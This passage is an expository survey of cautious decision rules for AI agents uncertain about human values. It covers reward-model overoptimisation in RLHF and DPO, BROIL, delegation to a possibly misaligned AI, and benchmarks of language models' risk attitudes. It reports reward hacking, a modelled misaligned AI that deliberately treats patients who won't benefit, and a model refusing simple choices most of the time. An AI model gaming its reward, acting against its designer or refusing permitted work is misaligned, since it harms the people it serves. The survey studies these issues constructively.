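For the normal-distribution model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined. The low quantile worked because the two halves of the data disagreed about the harmful answers. It wouldn't have helped with a danger that both groups of raters overlooked. The tests also covered only which answers a reward model prefers. Neither paper trained a chatbot on the cautious scores, and such a chatbot might have learned to produce the harmful answers that the quantile still rates too highly.

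*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) estimates the quantiles directly. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a language model with a reward model.) Quantile regression uses the kind of lopsided penalty that Manski described. The resulting distribution can have several peaks, such as one for raters who value an answer's helpfulness and another for those who object to its content. Reinforcement learning can then maximise a low quantile instead of the mean.

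### Caution about unfamiliar answers

An ensemble can agree about an answer unlike anything in its training data and still be wrong. Some methods therefore measure how unfamiliar an answer is. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, do this with a single reward model. The model's last layer turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, e, and multiplies these by learned weights to get a rating. The uncertainty of the rating is

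U = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where M summarises the lists for all the training examples and b sets the width of the confidence region. Suppose the training data contain 100 examples of one feature and a single example of another. Leaving out a small correction term, U is 0.1b for a new answer with the common feature and b for an answer with the rare one.

In a test with a 13-billion-parameter gold model, this measure rose as the reward model's ratings drifted from the gold ratings. Disagreement within an ensemble of three smaller reward models was a less reliable signal, especially on the TL;DR summarisation dataset.

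Zhang and colleagues then trained a language model against the reward function in the confidence region that was worst for its answers as a whole, much like the whole-route method for the robot. They proved that this is less conservative than penalising each answer for its own uncertainty. They also found that it worked better, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the opposite for the robot. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues could calculate the worst function exactly, while the robot had to rely on a limited sample.

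In the final comparison, the reward models were trained on human preferences, and the answers were judged using both human labels and GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Human labels were included because GPT-4's verdicts depended on the order of the answers. The table shows how often each cautious method won and lost against another method. Most of the remaining results were ties.

| Comparison | Anthropic dialogue data: won / lost | TL;DR summaries: won / lost |
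|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer, against no caution | 33.5% / 27.0% | 50% / 30% |
| Worst case overall, against no caution | 31.0% / 20.0% | 75% / 18% |
| Worst case overall, against no caution but with reference answers | 35.5% / 25.0% | 55% / 39% |
| Worst case overall, against penalty on each answer | 36.0% / 24.5% | 67% / 30% |
| Worst case overall, against ensemble with variance penalty | 43.0% / 30.5% | 77% / 20% |

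Both kinds of caution improved the answers, but the advantage of the overall worst case is smaller than it looks in the table, because that method also used *reference answers*, acceptable answers that the language model should try to beat. A version without them lost to the full method by 74% to 17% on the summaries. The third row gives the fairest estimate of what the overall worst case adds, because both sides had reference answers. The ensemble in the last row was also at a disadvantage, because it used three reward models with 3 billion parameters each, while the other side used a single model with 7 billion.

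Newer work confirms that unfamiliar answers are a weak point for ensembles. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, used an 8-billion-parameter gold model in place of human judges. They checked whether each answer contained any *token*, a word or part of a word, that the reward model's training data did not support at that point in the text. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the answers had only supported tokens, but on only 58.10%, not far above chance, when they had unsupported ones. Unsupported answers also became more common as training went on.

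Ensembles of four reward models still overoptimised in this test, whether they used the lowest rating or a variance penalty. Dai and colleagues instead gave every unsupported token the lowest possible value and left the values of supported tokens unchanged. With this method, the gold rating rose throughout training and ended higher than with any alternative. The method can guard against an error that every reward model shares, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between them. But it protects only against errors about unfamiliar answers, and Dai and colleagues assume that the reward model is accurate on the kind of data it learned from. They also note that human preferences vary more than a gold model's ratings.

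Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tuned a reward model to give pessimistic ratings. On the TL;DR data, they then trained a language model to maximise those ratings with no KL penalty and without reward hacking. The language model performed well even though it moved far from the data it started with. Dai and colleagues also avoided overoptimisation at distances where a KL penalty failed. Both results suggest that distance from the original model is a crude measure of danger, because some answers far from the original model's are good and a reward model can rate them correctly.

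### Pessimism without a reward model

Many developers now skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons of answers, a method called *direct preference optimisation* (DPO). DPO can overoptimise too, because it treats the preferences it infers from limited data as exact. If answer A seems very slightly better than answer B, DPO favours A even when there is much less data about A.

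Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, apply worst-case reasoning to DPO. They divide the comparisons into separate subsets and train one version of the language model on each. The combined system gives each answer a probability based on the lowest probability that any version assigns to it. Suppose two versions give three answers these probabilities:

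| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Version 2 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Lowest | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| Combined | 20% | 60% | 20% |

To get the last row, the system divides each answer's lowest probability by the total of these probabilities, 50%. This leaves out a correction that puts the versions on a common scale. The result favours answer 2, which is not the top answer in either version but has a reasonable probability in both. Averaging the two versions would favour answers 1 and 3, at 35% each.

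The total also determines how many answers the system has to draw before it accepts one. It draws an answer from one version and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any version gives that answer, divided by the probability the chosen version gives it. Here it would accept half of its draws, so it would need two on average. It takes longer to answer when the versions disagree more.

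Barla and colleagues prove that, when the numbers of prompts and answers are finite, their method can compete with any policy that the data cover well. Ordinary DPO may do much worse than such a policy unless the data also cover every alternative. Their method improved on DPO for three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and also did well with one of 34 billion. Training on separate subsets makes a few misleading comparisons less likely to affect every version. But all the versions start from the same language model, and if the people who supplied the comparisons share a bias, every subset will contain it.

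## When caution becomes inaction, and who should set its level

A rule that guards against the worst case can stop an agent from making worthwhile changes. An economic model of people trading mugs helps explain why cautious agents so often leave things as they are.

### Why a cautious agent keeps what it has

People usually ask for more money to give up a mug than they would pay to get one. Economists call this the *endowment effect*, and most explain it by assuming that losses weigh more than equal gains. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2024), in *Caution and Reference Effects*, derive it without that assumption. In their Cautious Utility model, a person is unsure how much a mug is worth to her and judges every trade by whichever of the possible values makes it look worst.

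Suppose a mug may be worth $1 or $2 to someone who follows the maxmin rule, which judges each trade by its worst case. If she buys a mug for z dollars, she gains either 1 − z or 2 − z, so she pays at most $1. If she sells one for r dollars, she gains either r − 1 or r − 2, so she asks for at least $2. At $1.50, she won't buy a mug if she has none or sell one if she has one. Her beliefs and caution are the same in both cases, and only her starting point differs.

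The same reasoning applies to a maxmin agent that uses the default as its zero point. It makes a change only if the change is an improvement under every hypothesis, so adding hypotheses can only reduce the number of changes it makes. Suppose each hypothesis independently has a 90% chance of favouring a given change. About 59% of changes pass with five hypotheses, but only about 0.5% pass with 50, even though on average 90% of the hypotheses still favour each change.

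If uncertainty causes the gap between buying and selling prices, the gap should be smaller for familiar goods. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite a 2002 review of 45 studies in which Horowitz and McConnell found this pattern. The ratio of selling price to buying price was highest for public goods and other goods without a market, lower for ordinary private goods, and lowest for forms of money. Experienced traders also show a much smaller gap for goods they trade often. The evidence is weaker for the usual explanation, that people ask more to sell because losses weigh more than gains. It implies that people with the largest gaps should also be the most reluctant to take an even bet to win or lose the same amount, but a study of four large representative samples found no such relationship.

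The gap shrinks when people learn that the market price lies between the usual buying and selling prices, and grows when they hear of a very high or very low price. Suppose the person with the mug hears that others value theirs at $1.50, and gives their opinion a weight of between 30% and 60%. Her range of possible values narrows from $1–$2 to $1.15–$1.85. If the others valued their mugs at $6, her range would become $2.50–$4.40, and the gap would nearly double. A planner that asks residents about their values may likewise become less willing to act if the answers are far from anything it had considered.

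### When doing nothing does harm

Keeping the default is safe only if the default is harmless. Suppose the garden has a pond that will silt up unless the planner dredges it. The residents may love the pond or not care about it, with equal probability. Compared with the pond as it is today, the scores are:

| Action | They love the pond | They don't care |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it | −20 | 0 |
| Dredge it | −5 | −5 |

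Maxmin selects dredging the pond, because the worst case is −5 if the pond is dredged and −20 if it is left alone. But if the planner measures both actions as changes from doing nothing, leaving the pond scores 0 under both hypotheses, while dredging scores +15 or −5. Maxmin then selects leaving the pond to silt up. The posterior mean favours dredging by five points under both ways of scoring. For a cautious rule to guard against a harmful default, the designer has to count the results of doing nothing like the results of any other action.

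*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* gives an example in which caution leads to more action. Its method, BROIL, maximises

λ × mean + (1 − λ) × CVaR,

where λ runs from 0 (full caution) to 1 (the posterior mean). In one experiment, a factory has machines that go through four stages of ageing, and at each stage it can replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing has a low average cost, but also a small chance of a very high cost, which grows as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from the prior and calculated CVaR over the worst 1% of them.

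At λ = 1, the best policy never replaces any parts. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaces them at the second and third stages and always does so at the fourth. Intermediate policies give up a little average performance for a large improvement in the worst cases. The λ = 0 policy replaces parts because the possible damage from neglect is part of the score. It randomises at the middle stages because the costs of replacement and neglect vary separately, so doing some of each is a hedge.

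### Choosing a value for λ

For the four garden actions, with CVaR taken over the worst 40% of the posterior, BROIL's formula gives these values:

| λ | A (festival ground) | B (playing fields) | C (paths and benches) | D (mended gate) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −15 | −2 | 1 | D |
| 0.4 | −5.6 | −8.0 | 0.4 | 1 | D |
| 0.55 | −0.2 | −5.4 | 1.3 | 1 | C |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | −1.1 | 2.8 | 1 | A |
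| 1 | 16 | 2.4 | 4 | 1 | A |

The planner mends the gate if λ is below 0.5, adds the paths and benches if it is between 0.5 and 0.6, and builds the festival ground if it is above 0.6. Choosing the paths and benches over the gate raises the mean by 3 points and lowers the CVaR by 3, so it is worthwhile once the mean has as much weight as the CVaR. Choosing the festival ground over the paths and benches raises the mean by 12 but lowers the CVaR by 18, so the mean needs one and a half times as much weight as the CVaR.

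The paths and benches rank first over only a tenth of the range of λ, so a council that picked λ = 0.65 as a moderate setting would get the most extreme project on the list. It would do better to compare the actions' means and CVaRs before choosing λ.

The zero point also mattered in another BROIL experiment, in which a robot learned from one demonstration of a route to an exit. The route crossed only white cells, so the robot had little information about red ones, which lay on the shortest path from some starting points. When the researchers scored each policy by its own return, the most cautious policy took a shortcut through one red cell, because white cells probably carried a penalty too and a long detour would cross more of them. When they scored each policy by its improvement on the demonstrator, the most cautious policy avoided red cells altogether. An earlier worst-case method also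 avoided red cells, but it was designed to match the demonstration so closely that it did not always reach the exit quickly. BROIL did better than that method on both the mean and CVaR.

Javed and colleagues extended BROIL to robots that move continuously and don't know in advance how their actions will affect their surroundings. In one task, crossing a patch of grey ground gained the robot 5 points on average but carried a 5% chance of losing 500. With a high λ the robot drove straight across, and with a low λ it took a longer route around. Training became unstable near λ = 0, the fully cautious setting, and the robot did worse there on both the mean and CVaR than it did at λ = 0.2.

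In another task, a robot had to pick up rubbish and stay out of a grey border, using only three comparisons between demonstrations. A robot that maximised the posterior mean collected 1.6 pieces per episode and spent 1.2 steps in the border. A robot that learned the posterior the same way but used λ = 0.8 collected 8.4 pieces and spent 0.1 steps there. The averaged reward function gave about as much credit for staying in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so the first robot had little reason to collect any. Many of the individual hypotheses penalised merely staying in the white area, so the cautious robot couldn't rely on that reward and collected rubbish instead.

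The researchers reported the best λ they found for this task, judged by the robot's true performance. For a simulated boxing game, the best value was 0.3. An agent that is unsure what people value can't tune λ this way because it can't observe its true score.

### Limiting the downside from outside

A designer can also restrict what an agent can do. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who may let an AI decide which patients receive a treatment. The AI either shares the designer's objective or has the opposite one, and the designer doesn't know which. Treating a patient who benefits scores 1, treating one who doesn't scores −1, and treating no one scores 0. The designer knows what share of each group would benefit, sets how many people in each group the AI may treat, and limits the information the AI can use.

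The designer ranks arrangements by η × worst case + (1 − η) × best case, a criterion the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed in 1951. Unlike BROIL, this criterion needs no probabilities. Fudenberg and Liang use the term *risk-reward frontier* for the set of arrangements where the designer can't improve one case without worsening the other.

Suppose the treatment would help 4/9 of a group, and the AI can use any information but must treat 4/9 of the group. An aligned AI picks the people who would benefit and scores 4/9 per person, while a misaligned AI picks only people who would not benefit and scores −4/9. With unrestricted information, the frontier is always a straight line on which each additional point of best-case gain adds one point of worst-case loss. At η = 5/8, requiring the AI to treat 4/9 of the group is worth −1/9, so the designer would rather treat nobody.

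Restricting the AI's information makes delegation worthwhile. Suppose the information never puts anyone's chance of benefiting below one third, and the AI may treat only a sixth of the group. An aligned AI may still be able to find people who all benefit, for a score of 1/6. At least a third of the people a misaligned AI treats will benefit, so the worst case is −1/18. At η = 5/8, the arrangement is worth +1/36. The information can be as precise as possible about who will benefit, but it must not identify who won't. The reverse holds for groups in which most people benefit.

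Fudenberg and Liang prove that a designer who accepts more downside delegates first in the groups whose success rates are closest to 50%, then in groups further away. In their example with three age groups, the optimal restrictions imply these limits:

| Age group | Share who benefit | Designer delegates if η is below |
|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.56 |

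The order depends on how well the designer can limit the damage. No restriction can guarantee everyone a chance of benefiting above the group's average. In the youngest group, guaranteeing a chance close to 4/9 removes most of the worst-case loss. In the oldest group, even with the highest possible guarantee, a misaligned AI can treat people when nine in ten of them won't benefit.

The model leaves out AI systems that are only partly aligned, and its designer is unsure about the AI's objective, not about what patients value. But the garden planner can also benefit from outside limits. Suppose the council requires all work to be reversible, so that no score can fall below −5. The planner then mends the gate only if λ is below about 0.11, instead of 0.5. It adds the paths and benches if λ is between about 0.11 and 0.24, and builds the festival ground if λ is higher. If the council can prevent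 severe losses itself, the planner has less reason to avoid them by doing nothing.

### Whose attitude should count

Someone still has to choose λ, η or β. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two roles an AI agent can have. A *proxy* represents its user and should take risks as the user would. For example, an assistant that arranges meetings in someone's name would represent her badly if it were much bolder than she is. An *off-the-shelf tool* exists to get good results, so its developer may set its attitude to risk or limit the user's choice.

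The appropriate role depends partly on whether people care about risk itself or only about results. Suppose a financial adviser secretly stakes a cautious client's retirement savings on a long shot and wins. If the client cares only about money, she has lost nothing she values, but if she also cares how much risk people take with her savings, the adviser has harmed her interests despite the profit.

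A user's attitudes to risk can also conflict with each other. Someone who wants a secure retirement may reject every risky investment and end up with much less money than a mixed portfolio would almost certainly have given her. An agent that copied her caution about each investment would make her retirement less secure. Clatterbuck and colleagues also think some attitudes are too reckless to copy, such as that of a driver who wants an autonomous car to go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit.

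Often the agent doesn't know the user's attitude to risk, or has many users with different attitudes. Lara Buchak argues that it should then assume the most cautious attitude within reason. In her example, the seat belts in the back of a shared car are broken. The driver would need everyone's permission to set off with the belts broken, but not to fix them first and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

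Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this considers the harm of exposing people to losses but not the harm of depriving them of gains. A client whose planner is too timid loses a chance at income she wanted, and future income is the same kind of good as savings. Treating the loss as much worse than the missed gain is already strongly risk-averse. A developer who chooses a cautious default is therefore using their own caution to decide which attitude to risk to choose.

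Buchak's example is persuasive because the safe choice takes only a few extra minutes. In the garden, mending the gate gives up 3 points of mean value compared with the paths and benches, and 15 compared with the festival ground. With the pond, the apparently safe choice may destroy something the residents love. Her principle is therefore most convincing when caution gives up little and the possible loss is irreparable, and a developer has to check both conditions before adopting it.

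The planner could also let λ depend on the value hypothesis, since an account of what the residents value can include how much risk they would want the planner to take. Suppose λ should be 0.2 if they love the old garden or want quiet, 0.55 if they want a bit of everything, and 1 if they want sport or festivals. The average λ, weighted by the hypotheses' probabilities, is 0.59, so the planner adds the paths and benches. Under Buchak's principle, if all these attitudes to risk are reasonable, λ is 0.2 and the planner mends the gate.

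Setting the level of caution from the residents' own attitudes to uncertainty respects their views more than using a number the designer picks. But the planner still needs a rule for combining conflicting attitudes, and averaging them means being neutral towards uncertainty about the attitudes themselves. A person's attitude may also depend on the decision, so someone who enjoys betting on horses may still want the agent to ask before it redesigns her garden.

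AI systems have attitudes to risk that perhaps nobody chose. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered nine language models a choice between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 or 0, and varied the sure number to find each model's certainty equivalent. Because the sure amounts rise in whole tokens, a model that follows the average switches to the sure option between 9 and 10 and gets a measured value of about 9.5. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the value rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

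Most of the newer models were close to risk-neutral, even in many realistic scenarios. Older models usually calculated the expected value correctly too, but their choices more often departed from it because of details of the situation. Many users aren't risk-neutral. In one experiment that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56% to 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition.

Five of the nine models behaved differently depending on who would receive the tokens, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for any other recipient. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 for itself and 7.76 for a person, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 valued it at 9.10 and 7.98 respectively. GPT-5.6 gave 9.50 for every recipient, even when the researchers told it to estimate what the person would prefer.

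Claude Opus 5 also became more cautious as the stakes rose. It discounted a gamble by about 5% when the gamble's average value was $10, and by about 15% when it was $10 million. A fund manager who tested the model with a small sum would therefore find it more cautious with the whole portfolio. These tests used hypothetical choices with known odds, so they don't show how the models act when they are unsure what people value.

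Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. It refused 69% of the time when the tokens were for a human, with no money attached, and every time when they were for itself. In a scenario about how many decisions an AI could make without human review, it refused 89% of the time when the researchers described the gamble first, but only 1% when they described the sure option first. Mikaelson and colleagues think the refusals were probably a reaction to the wording rather than the decision, but they couldn't confirm this because the safety filter's refusals come without reasons.

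## Whether a sequence of choices can exploit a cautious agent

A rule that handles each choice sensibly can still lead an agent to make a plan and then abandon it, because at the next step a different action is best under the same rule. An agent is *dynamically consistent* if, at each later step, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. An agent that maximises the posterior mean and updates by Bayes' rule is always dynamically consistent, but cautious agents often aren't.

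### A plan that fails after the coin lands

Suppose a planner has one free plot and two equally likely hypotheses about what the residents want from it:

| Action | Somewhere to play | Somewhere quiet |
|---|---|---|
| X (playground) | 10 | 0 |
| Y (reading garden) | 0 | 10 |
| Z (lawn) | 4 | 4 |

The planner could toss a fair coin and build the playground on heads and the reading garden on tails. Under either hypothesis, this plan has an even chance of scoring 10 or 0, so its expected score is 5. A maxmin planner prefers it to the lawn, which scores 4.

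Then the coin lands heads. The planner has learned nothing about the residents, but it now has to compare the playground, with a lowest score of 0, and the lawn, with a lowest score of 4. It builds the lawn, as it would have done after tails. Whichever hypothesis is true, it ends with 4 points, while its original plan had an expected score of 5. Before the toss, it would have given up as much as 1 point to commit itself to following the result.

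Other rules give these values:

| Rule | Coin plan before the toss | X after heads | Z | Choice after heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 5 | 5 | 4 | X |
| Exponential smooth, β = 20 | 5 | 4.4 | 4 | X |
| Exponential smooth, β = 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 4 | Z |
| CVaR at 40% | 5 | 0 | 4 | Z |
| 25% quantile | 5 | 0 | 4 | Z |
| Maxmin | 5 | 0 | 4 | Z |

An agent using the exponential smooth rule keeps the plan if β is above about 12.2, and one using CVaR keeps it only if the average covers more than 83% of the posterior. The playground's value is 0 at any quantile below 50% and 10 at any quantile above 50%, so an agent using a higher quantile would build it without tossing a coin.

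The coin is useful to a cautious agent only until it lands, because the spread between the hypotheses then returns.

A contractor could make money from this. Suppose the planner has ordered the lawn, and the contractor offers to replace it with the coin toss for half a point. The maxmin planner accepts, because the toss is worth 4.5 to it after the fee and the lawn is worth 4. When the coin lands, the contractor offers to switch back to the lawn for three points. The planner accepts again, because the lawn is worth 1 after that fee and the playground's worst case is 0. The planner has the lawn again but has lost 3.5 points under both hypotheses. Philosophers call such a series of trades a *money pump*, because the contractor can repeat it.

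If tosses are free, the planner might never build anything, because it always values a new toss at 5 and the result of the last toss at 0.

### Learning about the hypotheses themselves

Maxmin over all the hypotheses is consistent if the agent learns only about the hypotheses and the evidence is conclusive. Suppose the evidence will reveal which of several groups, E₁, E₂ and so on, contains the true hypothesis. A plan chooses an action aₖ for each group, and its lowest score is

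minᵢ sᵢ(plan) = minₖ [ min over i in Eₖ of sᵢ(aₖ) ].

Raising the lowest score within one group cannot reduce the lowest score overall. The agent can therefore wait to see which group is left, apply maxmin to that group, and do as well as it would with any plan made at the start.

Suppose the garden planner will find out for certain whether the residents love the garden as it always was. If they do, the planner mends the gate and scores 1. If they don't, the planner chooses the paths and benches, which have the highest minimum score across the remaining four hypotheses, at 6. The planner was happy with both choices beforehand and has no reason to change either.

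However, conclusive evidence about values is rare. Suppose a survey correctly identifies what the residents want from the free plot 80% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. Following the survey scores 8 under both hypotheses. But if the survey favours play, a maxmin planner still can't rule out that the residents want quiet, so it values the playground at 0 and builds the lawn. It loses four points, compared with one in the coin example. The exponential smooth rule does better because it uses the new probabilities. Even at β = 5, it values the playground at 5.9 after such a survey and builds it.

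### Paying not to know

Economists have argued about such cases for decades, mostly using uncertainty about the contents of urns rather than about human values. *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2009) argues that these cases show the typical choices in Ellsberg's urn problems to be irrational, even if each looks reasonable on its own.

The main example in the draft *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008) uses an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the rest are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent wins 10 if the ball drawn is yellow and can also bet on either black or red to win 10. The agent considers every possible mix and applies maxmin. Betting on red is worth 6.7, because the agent then wins on both red and yellow, which together make up 2/3 of the balls in every mix. Betting on black is worth only 3.3, because there may be no yellow balls.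 The agent therefore plans to bet on red.

Suppose the agent learns before betting that the ball is not yellow. If it updates each possible mix by Bayes' rule, the probability of black is between 1/3 and 1 and the probability of red is between 0 and 2/3. The bet on black is worth 3.3 and the bet on red is worth 0, so the agent switches to black.

An agent that doesn't foresee the switch may pay a small fee to be able to bet on red later, and then bet on black, which it could have done without the fee. An agent that does foresee the switch prefers to bet before it finds out whether the ball is yellow. It would pay up to 3.3 to stay uninformed, which Good's theorem rules out for an agent that maximises the mean.

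The agent could instead force itself to stick to its plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that it would then take account of *sunk costs*, money it has already spent and can't recover. Suppose yellow pays nothing unless the agent first pays a fee. If the fee is 3, the best plan is to pay it and bet on red, which is worth 3.7. If the fee is 4, the best plan is to refuse and bet on black, which is worth 3.3. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the fee no longer matters and the same two bets remain. Yet it bets on red if it has paid the fee and on black if it hasn't.

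The economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff proposed a way of updating beliefs that produces this behaviour. After paying a fee of 3, the agent discards every mix in which fewer than a sixth of the balls are red, because those mixes would make it abandon its plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that the agent has no evidence against the mixes it discards.

The smooth ambiguity rule can also lead an agent to avoid information. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, give a similar example with prizes of $100 and a logarithmic φ. Their decision maker prefers the unambiguous bet at first and switches after hearing that the ball is not yellow. Beforehand, she values the unambiguous bet at about $66.70 and the other at about $63.80, so she would pay up to about $2.90 not to hear the news.

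Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest that people make Ellsberg's choices out of a habit that is useful elsewhere. Someone offering a bet on a horse or selling a used car may know more than the other party or be able to change the odds, so avoiding bets with unknown odds is sensible. In an experiment where nobody can change the urn, the same habit is a mistake. If this explanation is right, Ellsberg's choices give little support to caution about values, because nobody chooses what the residents want in order to defeat the planner. There are other reasons for caution, such as the possibility that the planner's model of human choice is wrong.

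### Planning around later choices

Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that an agent can foresee its later choices and plan for them. The agent should choose the best plan among those it will actually follow, a principle the economist Robert Strotz proposed in the 1950s. The planner with the free plot would then refuse the coin toss, because it knows it would build the lawn anyway. The contractor can't sell it anything, and the planner keeps its 4 points.

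The title refers to three things that a theorist might want:

- The theory allows any attitude to ambiguity.
- The agent carries out its original plan.
- The agent's later choices depend only on what can still happen, a property called *consequentialism*.

No theory can have all three in full. Siniscalchi gives up the second, while Hanany and Klibanoff give up the third. Expected utility theory has the second and third because it rules out the attitudes that Ellsberg described.

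Siniscalchi also denies that the agent in the urn example dislikes information. If it waits for the news, it learns something, but it also leaves the bet to its later self, which has different preferences. Testing for a dislike of information itself would mean letting the agent choose among complete plans, including some that use the news. Adding those plans could never make it worse off, because it could still choose one that ignores the news.

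He illustrates this with a variant in which the news is useful. Without the news, the agent can win either on black and yellow or on red alone, so the best it can do is 3.3. With the news, it could plan to bet on red if the ball is not yellow and take the yellow prize if it is. This plan is worth 6.7, so the news is worth 3.3 to an agent that can commit to it. An agent that can't commit will switch to black when it hears that the ball is not yellow, so the news is worth nothing to it.

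The coin example supports this diagnosis. A planner that can't bind itself would pay up to some amount for a machine that tosses the coin, starts the work and never displays the result. Since the result contains no information about the residents, the planner is paying for commitment rather than to avoid evidence about them.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate this and compare the agent with a smoker who throws away cigarettes. They say the smoker can't reason the craving away, but a decision maker who dislikes the choices her model of uncertainty will lead to can change the model. Siniscalchi answers that we should give people time to reconsider and then accept the preferences they still have. He agrees that an agent that fails to foresee its own switch is irrational, because it can end up with less in every case.

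His answer is more convincing for people than for a planner whose designer chooses its rule. The designer can change the rule, so it matters how much the planner loses by being inconsistent. Planning ahead prevents the sure loss, but the planner still gets 4 instead of 5 with the coin, and 4 instead of 8 with the survey.

### Building consistency into the rule

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 how to make maxmin consistent when the agent knows in advance what it will learn. Suppose it will learn whether event E₁ or event E₂ has happened. As Savochkin and colleagues explain, the agent's set of probability distributions must then have the *rectangular* form

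C = { w·μ₁ + (1 − w)·μ₂ : w in [w_min, w_max], μ₁ in C₁, μ₂ in C₂ }.

Here w is the probability of E₁, and C₁ and C₂ contain the distributions that are possible after each event. The set must include every combination of a possible value of w, a distribution from C₁ and a distribution from C₂.

When evidence about the value hypotheses is conclusive, the set of all distributions over them is already rectangular. The planner's set for the coin is not rectangular. The coin has nothing to do with the residents, so each distribution in the set gives the play hypothesis the same probability after heads as after tails. A rectangular set must also include distributions in which these probabilities differ. Under one of them, the residents want quiet if the coin lands heads and play if it lands tails, so the coin plan scores 0. With this larger set, the planner therefore builds the lawn from the start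 and never changes its mind.

This makes the planner consistent by having it treat a fair coin as though the coin might be linked to the residents' wishes in the worst possible way, so the planner no longer sees any value in the hedge. Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a different complaint, that a set can be rectangular for one piece of news and not for another. In their urn, the set of possible mixes is rectangular if the agent will learn whether the ball is black, but not if it will learn whether the ball is yellow. They think a theory of rational choice should determine what to do in both cases.

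The smooth rule has a similar remedy. In 2009 Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed *recursive* smooth preferences, under which an agent works backwards, finding the certainty equivalent of what would follow each piece of news and then combining these values. At β = 5, the planner values both the playground after heads and the reading garden after tails at 2.8. The coin's odds are known, so the planner takes a plain average, and the whole plan is worth 2.8. The planner builds the lawn from the start, again because the hedge has lost its value.

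A recursive rule usually differs from the ordinary smooth rule applied to whole plans. Savochkin and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the ordinary rule can be both consistent and consequentialist only when there is no ambiguity about which event will happen, when no ambiguity remains afterwards, or when φ is exponential and the agent's beliefs meet a further condition. The coin example uses an exponential φ, but the agent's beliefs do not meet that condition.

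The recursive rule can also lose its caution if the agent makes decisions very often. *Singular Control in Inventory Management with Smooth Ambiguity* (Archankul and Thijssen, 2025) reports a 2013 finding by Costis Skiadas that the effect of ambiguity aversion fades as the steps become shorter. This happens because the penalty for a small spread is roughly proportional to the square of the spread. If an agent divides an hour into 100 steps, each step has about a hundredth of the spread and a ten-thousandth of the penalty, so the total penalty is about a hundredth of what it would be for a single step. Other researchers have shown that the effect survives if the agent's caution depends on the length of the step.

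Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, rejects the assumption that a cautious agent must rank options the same way in every situation. He distinguishes how good an option is from how well the agent can defend choosing it from a particular list. In his version of Pascal's wager, a secular life scores −10 if any god exists and 0 otherwise. Following a religion scores 9 if its god exists, −11 if another god does, and −1 if none does. If there are m equally plausible religions and some god exists, choosing one at random scores −11 + 20/m on average. With more than 20 religions, a random choice is therefore worse on average than a secular life, whether or not a god exists. Nehring concludes that choosing one religion arbitrarily is no better than choosing at random, so a secular life is the most defensible choice. But if the government bans all but one religion, this argument no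 longer applies, and that religion may be worth choosing.

This gives the planner a possible defence for building the lawn after heads, since the reading garden is no longer on its list, but the residents still lose the point. Nehring makes a more useful suggestion, observing that an agent avoids these inconsistencies if it ranks one option above another only when every distribution in its set agrees. The coin toss is better than the lawn under both hypotheses, so the planner accepts it. After heads, neither the playground nor the lawn is better under both. If the planner also keeps to its current plan unless another option is better under both, it builds the playground.

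### Dynamic programming with unknown parameters

Inconsistency also makes good plans harder to compute. A *Markov decision process* is a standard model of a long series of choices. At each step the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves from its current state to another with a certain probability. *Dynamic programming* finds the best policy by giving each state a value, which is the reward for the next step plus the discounted average value of the states that may follow. The agent then needs only one number per state and doesn't have to compare whole plans.

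Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, ask which rules still allow this when the agent is unsure of the transition probabilities. They consider rules that depend only on the distribution of a policy's expected returns and never give a lower value when every return is higher. They prove that very few such rules work:

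| Unknown probabilities | Rules that allow dynamic programming over states |
|---|---|
| Stay the same throughout | Worst case, best case |
| Nature draws new ones at each step | Worst case, best case, mean |

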